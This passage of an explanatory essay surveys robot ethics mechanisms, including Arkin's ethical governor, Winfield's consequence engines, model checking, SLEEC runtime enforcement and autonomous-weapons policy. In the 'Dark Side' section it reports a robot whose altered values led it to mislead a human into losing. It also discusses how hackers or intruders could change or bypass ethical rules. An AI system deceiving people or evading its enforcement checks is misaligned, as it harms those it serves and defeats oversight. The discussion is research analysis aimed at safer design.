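These two powers have very different effects on safety. Suppose a proposed attack is unlawful, and the governor and the operator would each miss this one time in ten. If the operator can only veto, the attack goes ahead only when both miss the problem, which happens one time in a hundred if their errors are independent. If she can also force an attack and always acts on her own judgement, the governor's findings are only advice, and the attack goes ahead one time in ten. Even the lower figure is optimistic, because the operator and the governor probably depend on the same sensors and would make some of the same mistakes, and people are not always good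 at supervising machines.

An operator may sometimes have good reason to force an attack. For example, the governor may have misclassified a warehouse as a hospital while someone inside is firing on a school. But allowing this override violates the condition that nobody can skip the check, and does so when a commander most wants to attack. Arkin could keep his guarantee by letting operators only veto attacks, though some justified attacks would then not happen.

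### Human judgment in US policy

No government has required autonomous weapons to have a device like Arkin's. The US rules deal mainly with testing, approval and the role of people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon first issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The central requirement of that version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

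That phrase does not require a person to approve each target. An officer who decides to switch on a weapon in a certain area for a certain time has exercised some judgment, and the directive does not specify how much is appropriate. The directive is more specific about engineering. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request the operator's input. It must be protected against tampering, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

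Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Exemptions include weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against objects such as incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, and semi-autonomous weapons with no mode that their makers intend to be autonomous. Because the second exemption depends on intention, it may cover a weapon whose software could select targets by itself if the armed forces used it differently.

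Pentagon officials describe their practice in stronger terms than the directive uses. One told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Bloomberg also reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. In the new version, the Pentagon anticipates systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. Currently, a person starts the action. The doctrine also states that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

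On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A week later US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried update could weaken the safeguards and lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians. He also warned that an enemy might provoke such an accident to turn an American ally against hosting US forces. Such tampering would not require changing the software, because the enemy would only have to give the weapon false information.

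The 90 days ran out at the start of September. Officials were still revising the text that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of a *Washington Post* report. Part of the difficulty is deciding which weapons the policy should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS wants the definition to include the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. Arkin's governor, which sits between the decision and the weapon, would fall on the software side.

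Congress may put the current standard into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A law would be harder for a future defence secretary to change than a directive. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not explain what that judgment would look like.

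### The UN weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the existing laws of war already apply to these weapons. The treaty still lacks a protocol with prohibitions and limits written for autonomous weapons.

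A group of government experts met twice in 2026 to prepare one. At the end of its session in early September, nearly 130 states agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. The definition had been one of the main points of dispute. On the last day, US and Russian delegates pressed for changes for about 15 hours, Adevărul reported. The final text dropped requirements that a person verify targets identified by AI before an attack, that the weapons work predictably, and that states take ethical considerations into account.

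The treaty's members then met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, held every five years. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) set out campaigners' demand that it open negotiations on a binding protocol, with one year to finish them. About 100 countries favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

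The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

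A ban on targeting people would rule out the cemetery attack on soldiers that Arkin's governor had to judge, and any later attack on the same soldiers elsewhere. If a robot could attack only tanks and missiles, it would also have much less need to distinguish fighters from civilians such as shepherds, which Sharkey thinks it cannot do. It would still have to detect civilian vehicles near its target, such as a taxi parked beside a tank. States that want such a ban, or want to restore the human check on targets to the text, can argue for it over the next two years. They will need the consent of all 128 parties to the convention, including the two governments that pressed to weaken the text in September.

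## Winfield's robots that predict harm

Arkin's governor mainly compares a proposed attack with stored rules. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, instead has a robot predict how each of its possible actions would affect the people around it. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) call the component that makes these predictions a consequence engine. It simulates the robot and its surroundings, so the robot can test an action without carrying it out.

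The engine also simulates standing still, so the robot can predict the harm that would follow if it did nothing. Weld and Etzioni had left the First Law's rule against allowing harm through inaction out of their planner, and the hospital robot's filter did not cover it either.

### How the engine chooses an action

The engine repeats this cycle while the robot is moving:

1. A tracking system supplies the current position and heading of the robot and of everyone nearby.
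2. The engine simulates one possible action, along with what the other people will be doing in the meantime.
3. An evaluator scores the danger of the outcome for the robot and for each person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. The engine does the same for every other possible action.
5. A separate piece of logic compares the scores and passes the result to the robot's ordinary action selection.

In the last step, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the person.

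In the team's example, a person is walking toward a hole in the ground, and a robot nearby has four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls in |

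The person's scores differ, so the second branch applies. Her lowest score is 4, so the robot goes ahead right, into her path. This leads to a minor collision with her and a danger of 4 to the robot, which it could have avoided by standing still, but it keeps her from falling into the hole. If she were walking away from the hole and her score were 0 in every row, the first branch would apply, and the robot would go ahead left or stand still, depending on its task.

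In Nozick's terms, this rule is a goal that takes priority over the robot's other goals. It is not a side constraint, because it rules out no type of action in advance. The robot may even run into someone if every alternative is worse for that person. One advantage over the hospital robot's filter, which could block every action, is that this robot always has an action to take, since at least one must have the lowest score.

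As written, the rule requires the robot to act on any difference in the person's safety, however small. If driving into the hole would lower her danger from 1 to 0, the robot would have to drive in. Williamson's humanoids took over people's lives by acting on every risk they could remove. Winfield's team avoided this in their experiments by having the robot turn toward others only when danger was imminent.

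### The hole experiments

The team tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in a 220 by 180 cm arena. One e-puck, called A after Asimov, had the engine. Another, called H, stood in for a human. H could steer around obstacles but could not detect the hole, a 60 cm square that existed only in software. A motion-tracking system and the software supplied the positions of H and the hole, so A did not need to detect them with its own sensors.

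The engine ran on a laptop, since the simulation was too demanding for the robot's own computer. It started a new cycle every half second, and the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time. Each simulation looked 10 seconds ahead, so the number of actions it could try in one cycle was about:

0.5 × 600 / 10 = 30

In 10 seconds, H could travel 0.7 metres and A could travel 1 metre at most, so A had little time to spare in a rescue.

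The first experiment tested whether A could protect itself. Its goal lay beyond the hole, and a straight path would have led A into the hole. In the second experiment, H also headed straight for the hole. When the engine predicted that H would fall in, A left its route and drove into H's path. H's obstacle avoidance then turned H away from the hole, and A continued to its goal. The third experiment added another stand-in, H2, and both stand-ins headed for the hole from the same distance.

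| Experiment | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | Not reported | A avoided the hole every time |
| A and H | Not reported | A saved H every time |
| A, H and H2 | 33 | A saved at least one in about 58% of runs, and both in 9% |

The percentages for the third experiment correspond to A saving neither in 14 runs, one in 16 and both in 3.

The second experiment shows that a simple robot can predict and prevent an accident in real time, but it gives much weaker evidence about protecting people. A's engine assumed that H would keep going in a straight line, which was nearly true because the team had programmed H to do so. A person might have seen the hole and be about to stop, in which case the robot would run into her needlessly. She might also step around the robot and fall in anyway. The engine therefore needs more information than an ordinary filter does, because its predictions depend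 on what people will do next as well as where they are.

### Why the robot sometimes saved neither

In one run from the third experiment, A detected danger to the other two robots after 5.7 seconds. At 7.6 seconds it still had not chosen which to save, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance to save either. It then turned around and drove to its goal. In *On internal models part 2*, Winfield (2014) describes "dithering" in a failed run.

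A hesitated because H and H2 were in equal danger. The engine raises the scores of positions closer to a robot in danger, so A was drawn toward both robots and the scores favoured neither, much as Speedy was caught between two equal forces in "Runaround". The engine also chose afresh every half second, without storing its previous choice. This helped A correct its aim as it approached H, but it also meant that nothing made A continue a rescue it had begun.

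Robot A saved any of the others only because the robots never started at exactly the same positions and times. As a result, the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first. A went to that one, and occasionally had time to reach the other as well. If the team had controlled the starting conditions more precisely, A would probably have saved fewer.

The team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule "should be determined on ethical rather than engineering grounds". That is a good reason not to let engineers decide alone whether a robot should save a child before an adult. It is less convincing when there is no reason to prefer either person. A coin toss would have given each the same chance and let A start moving sooner, and hardly anyone thinks it better to save nobody. Leaving out the rule also had ethical consequences, since in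 14 runs both robots reached the hole.

### The humanoid version

Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield later built a version for the NAO, a humanoid robot 60 cm tall. Their design follows the simulation theory of cognition, which holds that people think by running through actions in their heads, using the same brain processes they use to act. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017), they used it to test whether a robot could follow all of Asimov's laws in their order of priority.

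They put the simulation and its evaluator in a separate "Ethical Layer" that checks the behaviour the rest of the robot proposes. As Arkin had argued, a separate layer is easier to examine on its own. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, had already formally verified a model of the earlier engine.

A second NAO played the human. The arena held two small tables, and the researchers designated one of them as dangerous. About once a second, the robot inferred from the direction of the human's gaze which table she was heading for. It then simulated going to each table and to three points along her predicted path, leaving out any place she would reach first. It scored the safety of each outcome with this formula, where d is her final distance from the dangerous table in metres:

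safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Her safety was about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 cm away and 0.92 at half a metre. The robot used the same formula for its own safety. If an action left her safety above 0.75, meaning she was more than about 36 cm from the table, the action's overall score depended on the robot's own safety and on whether it was obeying her orders, with obedience counting for more. At 0.75 or below, the overall score was equal to her safety.

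Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments:

- With no order and nobody in danger, the robot abandoned its original trip to the dangerous table and went to the safe one.
- When the human ordered it to the dangerous table, it went.
- When the human walked toward danger, it blocked her path, although this took it closer to the dangerous table than she was.
- When she walked toward danger after ordering it to the other table, it stopped her first and then carried out the order.

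The robot behaved as intended in all four. To prevent needless switching, it changed course only if the best action scored at least 0.2 more than the next best. That rule would not have solved the problem of H and H2. If two people were in equal danger, neither rescue would score 0.2 more than the other, so the robot, as described, would carry on with its task.

Vanderelst and Winfield think the model of the human may be the hardest part of such a robot to build. They assumed that the human walks in a straight line, stops when the robot comes within half a metre and likes the robot to follow her orders. The first two assumptions held because the "human" was a robot programmed to behave that way. They argue that a robot with a narrow job needs only a narrow model, such as a nursing robot that estimates how comfortable a patient is while it lifts her. But their own narrow model left out a person's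 reasons, so the robot would also block someone who was approaching the danger on purpose, perhaps to switch off a faulty heater.

Both versions also look only a short way ahead. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, point out that ethical governors and consequence engines judge single actions or short plans, while harm can build up over many steps that each seem acceptable. A delivery robot makes only a little noise each time it passes a ward at night, but twenty trips could keep the patients awake. A 10-second simulation would show neither the lost sleep nor the harm to a patient whose medicine arrives an hour late.

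### Ethics or only safety engineering

Winfield calls the e-puck "minimally ethical" and does not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* includes a description he quotes, which says that the robot can attend to "one kind of moral consideration", namely consequences. This is a much weaker claim than that it can choose the right action all things considered.

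Some critics think that even this uses the wrong vocabulary. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject all the reasons researchers give for building robots with moral reasoning. One reason is that such robots would be less likely to hurt people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that many machines can hurt people, and that manufacturers have always dealt with this through safety features or limits on where people use the machine. A lawn mower has a guard over its blades and a lift door has a sensor, and nobody proposes giving either of them moral reasoning.

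Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish between being in a morally important situation and having a moral role in it. A heart monitor in an intensive care ward is involved in matters of life and death, but it does not need to reflect on them. They argue that researchers who only want robots that do not hurt people should call them "safe robots", and that those who want something more must say what it is. The word "moral" invites users to believe that a robot cares about them, which could help a company sell it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study the issues.

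Their argument fits the first hole experiment well. A robot that avoids a hole is protecting itself, and its designers don't need to call that ethics. Winfield's own account in Robohub also supports their argument, because he says the same engine could block actions that are unsafe, unethical or merely against an industry standard. The designers' definition of "bad" determines which actions it blocks.

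Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that the choice between safety and morality is a false one. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they describe three situations in which safety is not enough. In the first, a robot could allow harm by doing nothing. For example, it might never push anyone into a river but also not help someone who had fallen in. In the second, it has to weigh one person's safety against another's. In the third, safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her medicine. They think a robot in these situations may need moral reasoning if it cannot leave the decision to a person, for example because there is no time.

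Winfield's experiments include the first two situations. When A leaves its route to save H, it takes a risk to protect someone else, which a guard on a lawn mower does not do. When A faces both H and H2, its measure of danger does not determine which one to save, so it needs another reason to choose. The third situation arises when the humanoid blocks a person who has decided to approach the dangerous table, because it puts her safety ahead of her choice.

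Formosa and Ryan are right that danger scores cannot settle such cases, but that doesn't mean the robot has to do the moral reasoning. A designer could decide in advance that A should toss a coin, or that a care robot should remind a patient about her medicine once and then leave her alone. The robot would follow a rule without weighing anything, as a cash machine does. Formosa and Ryan's case is stronger where designers cannot foresee the conflicts, as with a driverless car in traffic. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict where complex machines can operate, but Formosa and Ryan object that keeping driverless cars off ordinary roads would leave people exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous.

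Winfield accepted part of the criticism. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight researchers replied separately to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. In his reply, Winfield agreed that robots with explicit ethics are not inevitable. He called the proposed halt to commercial development premature because no such development had started. Only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed, and he valued them as a scientific test of whether anyone can model moral behaviour in a computer. He remained sceptical about using such robots in the real world.

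Susan and Michael Anderson defended a broader aim in the same article. They held that ethics means taking the best action available, which sometimes involves harm. A robot looking after a child might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a car. Winfield's example has the same structure, since the robot accepts a collision to prevent a fall. But the engine rates the collision as better only because its designers made the moral judgement when they scored a collision at 4 and a fall at 10.

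### The "Dark Side" argument

If the designers' scores determine whom the robot protects, changing those scores can change its behavior. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with a NAO robot that helped a stand-in for a human win a simple game. The robot predicted the stand-in's choice and intervened when that choice would be wrong. A small change to the values it used to judge outcomes made the same robot compete with the stand-in, and another made it mislead the stand-in into losing.

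Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming require the same knowledge. To protect someone, a robot must predict what she will do and what would be bad for her, and the better its predictions, the more harm it could do if its values were changed. This makes a consequence engine riskier to tamper with than a plain filter. If someone deletes the hospital robot's one-metre rule, the robot becomes careless around patients but does not start looking for ways to hurt them.

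They describe three ways in which a robot's values could go wrong:

- A manufacturer might build in subtle behaviour that exploits customers. The risk of scandal and compliance with ethical standards would discourage this, but no technical measure would prevent it.
- A user or technician might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Makers could prevent this by fixing the values permanently and giving neither group access to them.
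- Hackers might change the values, perhaps in a whole fleet of driverless cars at once. Vanderelst and Winfield consider this the most serious risk, and fixing the values would not rule it out.

Encryption would make hacking harder, and so would requiring the robot to confirm its rules with a secure server. But determined attackers might steal the keys, and the designer would have to decide what the robot does if the confirmation fails. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) suggested disabling the robot. In the 2018 version of the article, the robot would carry on without its explicit ethics. Disabling a car in traffic could cause an accident, but a car that carries on has lost its protection just when someone may be attacking it.

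Their conclusion also changed between the two versions. In 2016 they advocated ethical robots, provided governments backed them with regulation and law. By 2018 they thought even strong governance might not be enough, and that the danger of tampering raised "serious doubts over the wisdom" of putting ethical decision making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

That conclusion is persuasive for a robot that needs a detailed model of people only to make ethical decisions. It is less persuasive for driverless cars, which have to predict what pedestrians will do to avoid hitting them and would keep that ability without ethical rules. Vanderelst and Winfield admit that hackers can attack cars without such rules too, but argue that an explicitly ethical robot is easier to turn into a weapon because a few rules direct its behaviour. A designer could scatter the rules through the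 software to frustrate hackers, but that would also make them harder to audit.

Neither researcher calls for an end to laboratory work. In his contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield wrote that if explicitly ethical robots ever became practical, the public should be consulted first and regulators should then supervise them more closely than ordinary robots.

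## Rules that can be proved or enforced at run time

In Winfield's second hole experiment, the robot saved H in every run, but successful runs cannot prove that a robot will never fail. Engineers can seek a stronger guarantee in two ways. With formal verification, they prove before the robot starts work that its decision program always has a stated property. With runtime enforcement, they add software that monitors the robot as it works and intervenes when a rule applies.

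### How model checking works

The usual method of formal verification for robot decisions is model checking, which has three steps:

1. Engineers build a model of the decision program, with all the states it can be in and the steps that lead from one state to another.
2. They write the property in logic. For the hospital robot, it might be "always, if the robot enters the ward, it believes that the aisle is clear".
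3. A program called a model checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible step until it finds no new states. If the property fails in one of them, the checker reports the steps that led there. If it never fails, the property is proved for that model.

Suppose the hospital robot's decisions depend on four yes-or-no facts: whether it detects a patient in the aisle, whether the corridor is open, whether the medicine is urgent, and whether remote control is on. These facts have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the model checker has to cover them all. A tester might never try remote control with a patient in the aisle, but the model checker would show that the robot can enter the ward in that case. The designers would then find the bypass before it endangered a patient, provided they had included remote control in the model.

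Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations to check. Ten facts give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion, so engineers usually check the part of the robot that makes decisions and leave out the cameras and motors. Some checkers run the real program instead of a separate model. Java Pathfinder, which *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* describes, follows every path through a Java program, so the result applies to the code itself. Engineers still have to model the program's surroundings.

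### Ranked concerns on a runway

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a 2013 robotics conference paper, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to the ethical choices of an unmanned civilian aircraft. They assumed its ordinary plans were ethical and followed the Rules of the Air, the regulations pilots must obey. Ethical reasoning begins only when the aircraft has no ordinary plan left or one has failed. A route planner then suggests new plans and labels each with the ethical concerns it might breach. The decision-making part of the software, called the agent, chooses among them.

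Each concern has a rank, and a higher number means that breaching it is worse. The agent compares the ranks of the most serious concern that each plan might breach and prefers the plan for which that rank is lower. If two plans tie, it compares the next most serious concerns, and so on.

In one scenario, which the team developed after talking to a private pilot and a retired Royal Air Force navigator, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. Three ranked concerns decide what happens:

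| Plan | Most serious concern at risk | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Do not hit airport hardware, such as runway lights | 2 |
| Turn right | Do not hit people | 3 |
| Continue straight on | Do not hit a manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent turns left. Either turn might also damage the unmanned aircraft, but that concern has a rank of only 1, so avoiding the damage cannot justify going straight on.

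Another scenario shows how the agent breaks a tie. The aircraft is low on fuel and can land on an empty road or in a field with power lines. Either landing might damage critical infrastructure, which is ranked 4. Landing in the field might also hit objects on the ground, which is ranked 3, so the agent chooses the road.

The agent may breach any of these concerns when the alternatives are worse, so they are not side constraints in Nozick's sense. Dennis and colleagues call them "soft constraints". Arkin's ethical governor would block a forbidden plan, but this agent can always act as long as the planner offers a plan.

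The ranking ignores how likely or how severe a breach would be. Suppose the aircraft could not turn left. The agent would turn right, even if the manned aircraft was almost clear of the runway and turning right was certain to kill the worker. A human pilot would probably go straight on.

### What the proof established

For the proof, the team used a third scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the other aircraft matches the turn. The planner then offers three plans. Turning left breaks the right-turn rule, and returning to base risks hitting an aircraft. An emergency landing carries the same risk and breaches two lesser concerns. In the model, the other aircraft could appear or disappear at any point, so the checker covered every order in which the agent might try the plans.

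The team proved four properties, one for each concern. In words, they have this form:

always: if the agent believes its chosen plan breaches a concern, it believes every untried plan breaches that concern or one at least as serious

Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds. This is a proof, but of a very small model. Dennis and colleagues called it preliminary and left open whether the method would work for larger systems.

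The four properties also do not guarantee that an agent chooses the most ethical plan. Suppose the left turn has failed, and a badly programmed agent chooses the emergency landing over the return to base. Both plans breach the same top-ranked concern, so all four properties would still hold, but the landing is worse because it also breaches two other concerns. The team's agent does return to base, and the team wrote that further properties of this kind, which still have to be written and checked, could establish that it always chooses the most ethical plan.

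### Beliefs and outcomes

The properties are about what the agent believes, so the proof does not test whether those beliefs are correct. If a second worker were standing undetected to the left of the runway, the agent would turn left and hit him without violating any of the properties. In the experiments, the team wrote the planner's suggestions by hand for each scenario, so the labels were as accurate as the programmers could make them. A real planner would have to work out from sensor data which concerns each plan might breach.

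A robot can also make the right choice on accurate information at every step and still fail to protect someone. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield found this when they rebuilt Winfield's consequence engine for *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. They checked the engine by itself, with four possible actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human or the robot could fall into the hole, and either could be in a collision. Across all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases, they proved that the engine chooses an action predicted to leave a human in the hole only if every other action is too.

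They also put the engine in a robot on a simulated 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle and two people. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving toward the hole. One never fell in, but the other did with a probability of about 0.72.

The robot's first move explains the difference. Before either person was in danger, it went to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. By the time the second person was in danger, the hole was often between her and the robot, leaving no safe path to her. The engine evaluated only one action ahead, so it could not account for the corner being a bad place to start a rescue. The 0.72 figure shows that a proof about each choice does not guarantee a good outcome after several choices. It comes from a crude grid and does not estimate what a real robot would do.

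### The house that would not evacuate

A program can also apply its rules perfectly when the rules are wrong. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart-home program that used the doctrine of double effect to respond to a fire at night. The doctrine is a principle from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. One condition is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one.

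The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. They expected the house to turn on the lights and start an evacuation, for a total of 9. But people needed the lights to see their way out, so the plan used a bad consequence, the use of electricity, as a means to their safety, which the doctrine forbade. Starting an evacuation in the dark would not have helped, so the house did not evacuate.

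Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that having the people affected read and approve the rules is not enough. Each part of this model looked reasonable, and many readers would have missed the result. Dennis and Fisher recommend checking both that the program applies its rules correctly and that it chooses an agreed action in a particular scenario, such as always evacuating in a fire, by day or night. The second check can expose a bad rule, but only in scenarios that someone has thought of.

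The team that built the program could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean toward treating the use of electricity as a separate result of having the lights on. The electricity use would then no longer be a step toward safety, and the doctrine would allow the evacuation. Only the designers' description of the facts would change, yet the verdict would reverse, which is a reason to distrust the doctrine in cases nobody has checked.

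### SLEEC rules and their exceptions

Runtime enforcement also starts from rules, but it applies them while the robot is working. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SLEEC@run.time. SLEEC stands for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". The paper's example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes, where it guides patients through exercises, brings meals and receives health data from their smartwatches.

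A SLEEC rule has a default response, followed by exceptions. One of the robot's nine rules covers a patient who asks for food between meals:

- IF the patient asks for food and it is not mealtime, THEN explain why the patient cannot eat now
- UNLESS the patient's glucose is low, IN WHICH CASE give an approved snack and inform the nurse

This form is a partial answer to the particularist objection that moral rules always have exceptions. Designers can write in the exceptions they know about, and people who do not program can read them. The order of the exceptions matters, though, as the rule for a patient who has stopped exercising shows:

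1. By default, the robot shows the next exercise after one minute.
2. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, it encourages the patient to continue.
3. If it has already done that, it asks on its screen what the patient wants to do.
4. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse.

A reader might expect the fourth response whenever a patient is hurt. But when the team translated the rule into an executable model, they made each exception depend on all the earlier ones. With C0 for "the patient has stopped" and C1, C2 and C3 for the exceptions, the robot alerts the nurse only if:

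C0 AND C1 AND C2 AND C3

Suppose a patient finishes every repetition but strains her back on the last one. C1 is false because she did as many as expected, so the default applies and the robot shows her the next exercise. A patient who stops early because of pain gets encouragement first. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions. They say the robot's ordinary software should handle severe physical problems, which leaves moderate ones uncovered. The mealtime rule has a similar gap, since a patient who is awake but at risk of dangerously low blood sugar gets only a reminder to eat.

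### How the enforcer intervenes

SLEEC@run.time works in a loop:

1. A monitor turns sensor data into the conditions in the rules. For example, it counts a room at 26 °C or above as too warm.
2. When a condition changes, the enforcer runs the model of the rules to find out which obligations now apply.
3. An executor turns those obligations into tasks, such as displaying a question or calling a nurse.
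4. The robot carries out these tasks in place of what it had planned.

Unlike an ethical filter, this enforcer reacts to the situation and can start an action the robot never proposed, so it can deal with harm caused by inaction. But it does not check every action. If the robot drives too close to a patient and none of the nine rules covers distance, the enforcer does not respond. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with an incomplete set of rules can behave unacceptably.

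Four of the nine rules include an exception or response that involves alerting or informing a nurse. This is better than having the robot stop, as long as a nurse is free to come.

Staff can replace the rules while the robot is running, without changing its other software, and an intruder could do the same. In the timing tests, the enforcer ran on a separate computer connected to the robot by Wi-Fi, so a robot that lost its connection would presumably continue with its own plans without any ethical rules. Ensuring that nobody can skip or alter the check therefore depends on securing the network as well as the robot.

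### Expert review and robot tests

The team interviewed four academic experts, one at a time, and revised the rules as they went. The experts judged whether each rule would prevent unethical behaviour and reflected the right principles, and whether any rules were missing. They generally found the rules correct but suggested improvements. One change concerned a patient who wants the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm. Under the revised rules, the robot asks permission to leave the door open. If the patient refuses, it closes the door and alerts a nurse instead of starting the session.

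The experts did not always agree. For example, the robot may not share medical data without the patient's consent. Two experts thought this rule protected the patient's autonomy, but another regarded it as a legal requirement, and the team adopted that view.

All four experts were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC methods. That qualified them to judge whether the rules were well formed, but less so to judge whether they suited patients. A physiotherapist might have asked why an injured patient has to miss some repetitions before the robot calls for help.

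The team then ran 750 tests with random combinations of conditions supplied by software, using a small wheeled robot in place of the humanoid. The enforcer produced the expected obligations every time, and the whole process took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. In further tests with artificial sets of rules, the time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but evaluating sets of a realistic size still took only a few milliseconds.

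These tests do not prove that the enforcer is correct in every case. They also check only whether its output follows the rules, so they would not reveal a rule that requires the wrong thing. If one of the 750 cases had included the patient who strained her back after her last repetition, showing her the next exercise would have counted as a success.

The test on a real humanoid robot, PAL Robotics' ARI, used only the rule about a patient who stops exercising. The robot displayed an exercise and, when the rule's conditions were met, asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue. This showed that the enforcer can direct a real robot's behaviour. The prototype did not yet implement time limits, so it could not enforce that rule's one-minute rest. It also could not have enforced the mealtime rule, which gives the robot five minutes to wake a sleeping patient before it alerts a nurse.

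### Formal Raising

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, also rank ethical properties, but they make some of them strict. They aim to use such properties during an AI system's training as well as when it chooses actions. They wrote a small C program to demonstrate the choice of actions.

In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would breach the rule against endangering life, which has a priority of 100, while lying would breach truthfulness, which has a priority of 50. The program compares the two answers at the highest priority where they differ and chooses the lie. Nobody has to write an exception for lying to save a life, and the program still records that the lie breached truthfulness.

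The program rejects an action that breaches a strict property if some alternative breaches none. If every action breaches one, it is meant to report that no admissible action exists. It also reports a tie when the ranking cannot separate two actions. Such a report would have exposed the problem when Winfield's robot hesitated between H and H2. But designers still have to choose what the robot does after a report, such as asking a human for help.

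Strict properties can also produce bad results. In the demonstration, avoiding discrimination is strict, while protecting life is only the highest of the ranked properties. If the robot could save a life only by discriminating, the program would let the person die. Drechsler and Plump present their list as an illustration, not a recommended code of ethics. But a strict rule needs more scrutiny than a ranked one, because no ranked rule can override it.

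The C program works on its examples, but the process for training AI with such properties is only a design. Drechsler and Plump accept that any guarantee would hold only relative to the chosen rules and the program's model of the world. The program receives facts such as "this action endangers human life" as yes-or-no values and cannot check them.

### Mechanical Conscience

The mathematical framework in *Mechanical Conscience*, by Batzorig and colleagues, adds up breaches over time. At each step, the system calculates a deviation D, the weighted amount by which the robot exceeds its limits. D is zero if it exceeds none. The running total, which they call "mechanical guilt", is:

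G = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …

The number γ is at most 1, and a lower value gives later steps less weight. Suppose γ is 1 and the delivery robot exceeds the noise limit by one decibel on each of its twenty trips past a ward at night. If each excess decibel counts as 1, G reaches 20, which could alert staff to the problem.

But if every trip is one decibel below the limit, D and G are always zero, although the patients may sleep just as badly. The total counts only breaches, so it misses harm from steps that are all within the rules. To account for that harm, a designer would have to add a limit on the noise of the whole night.

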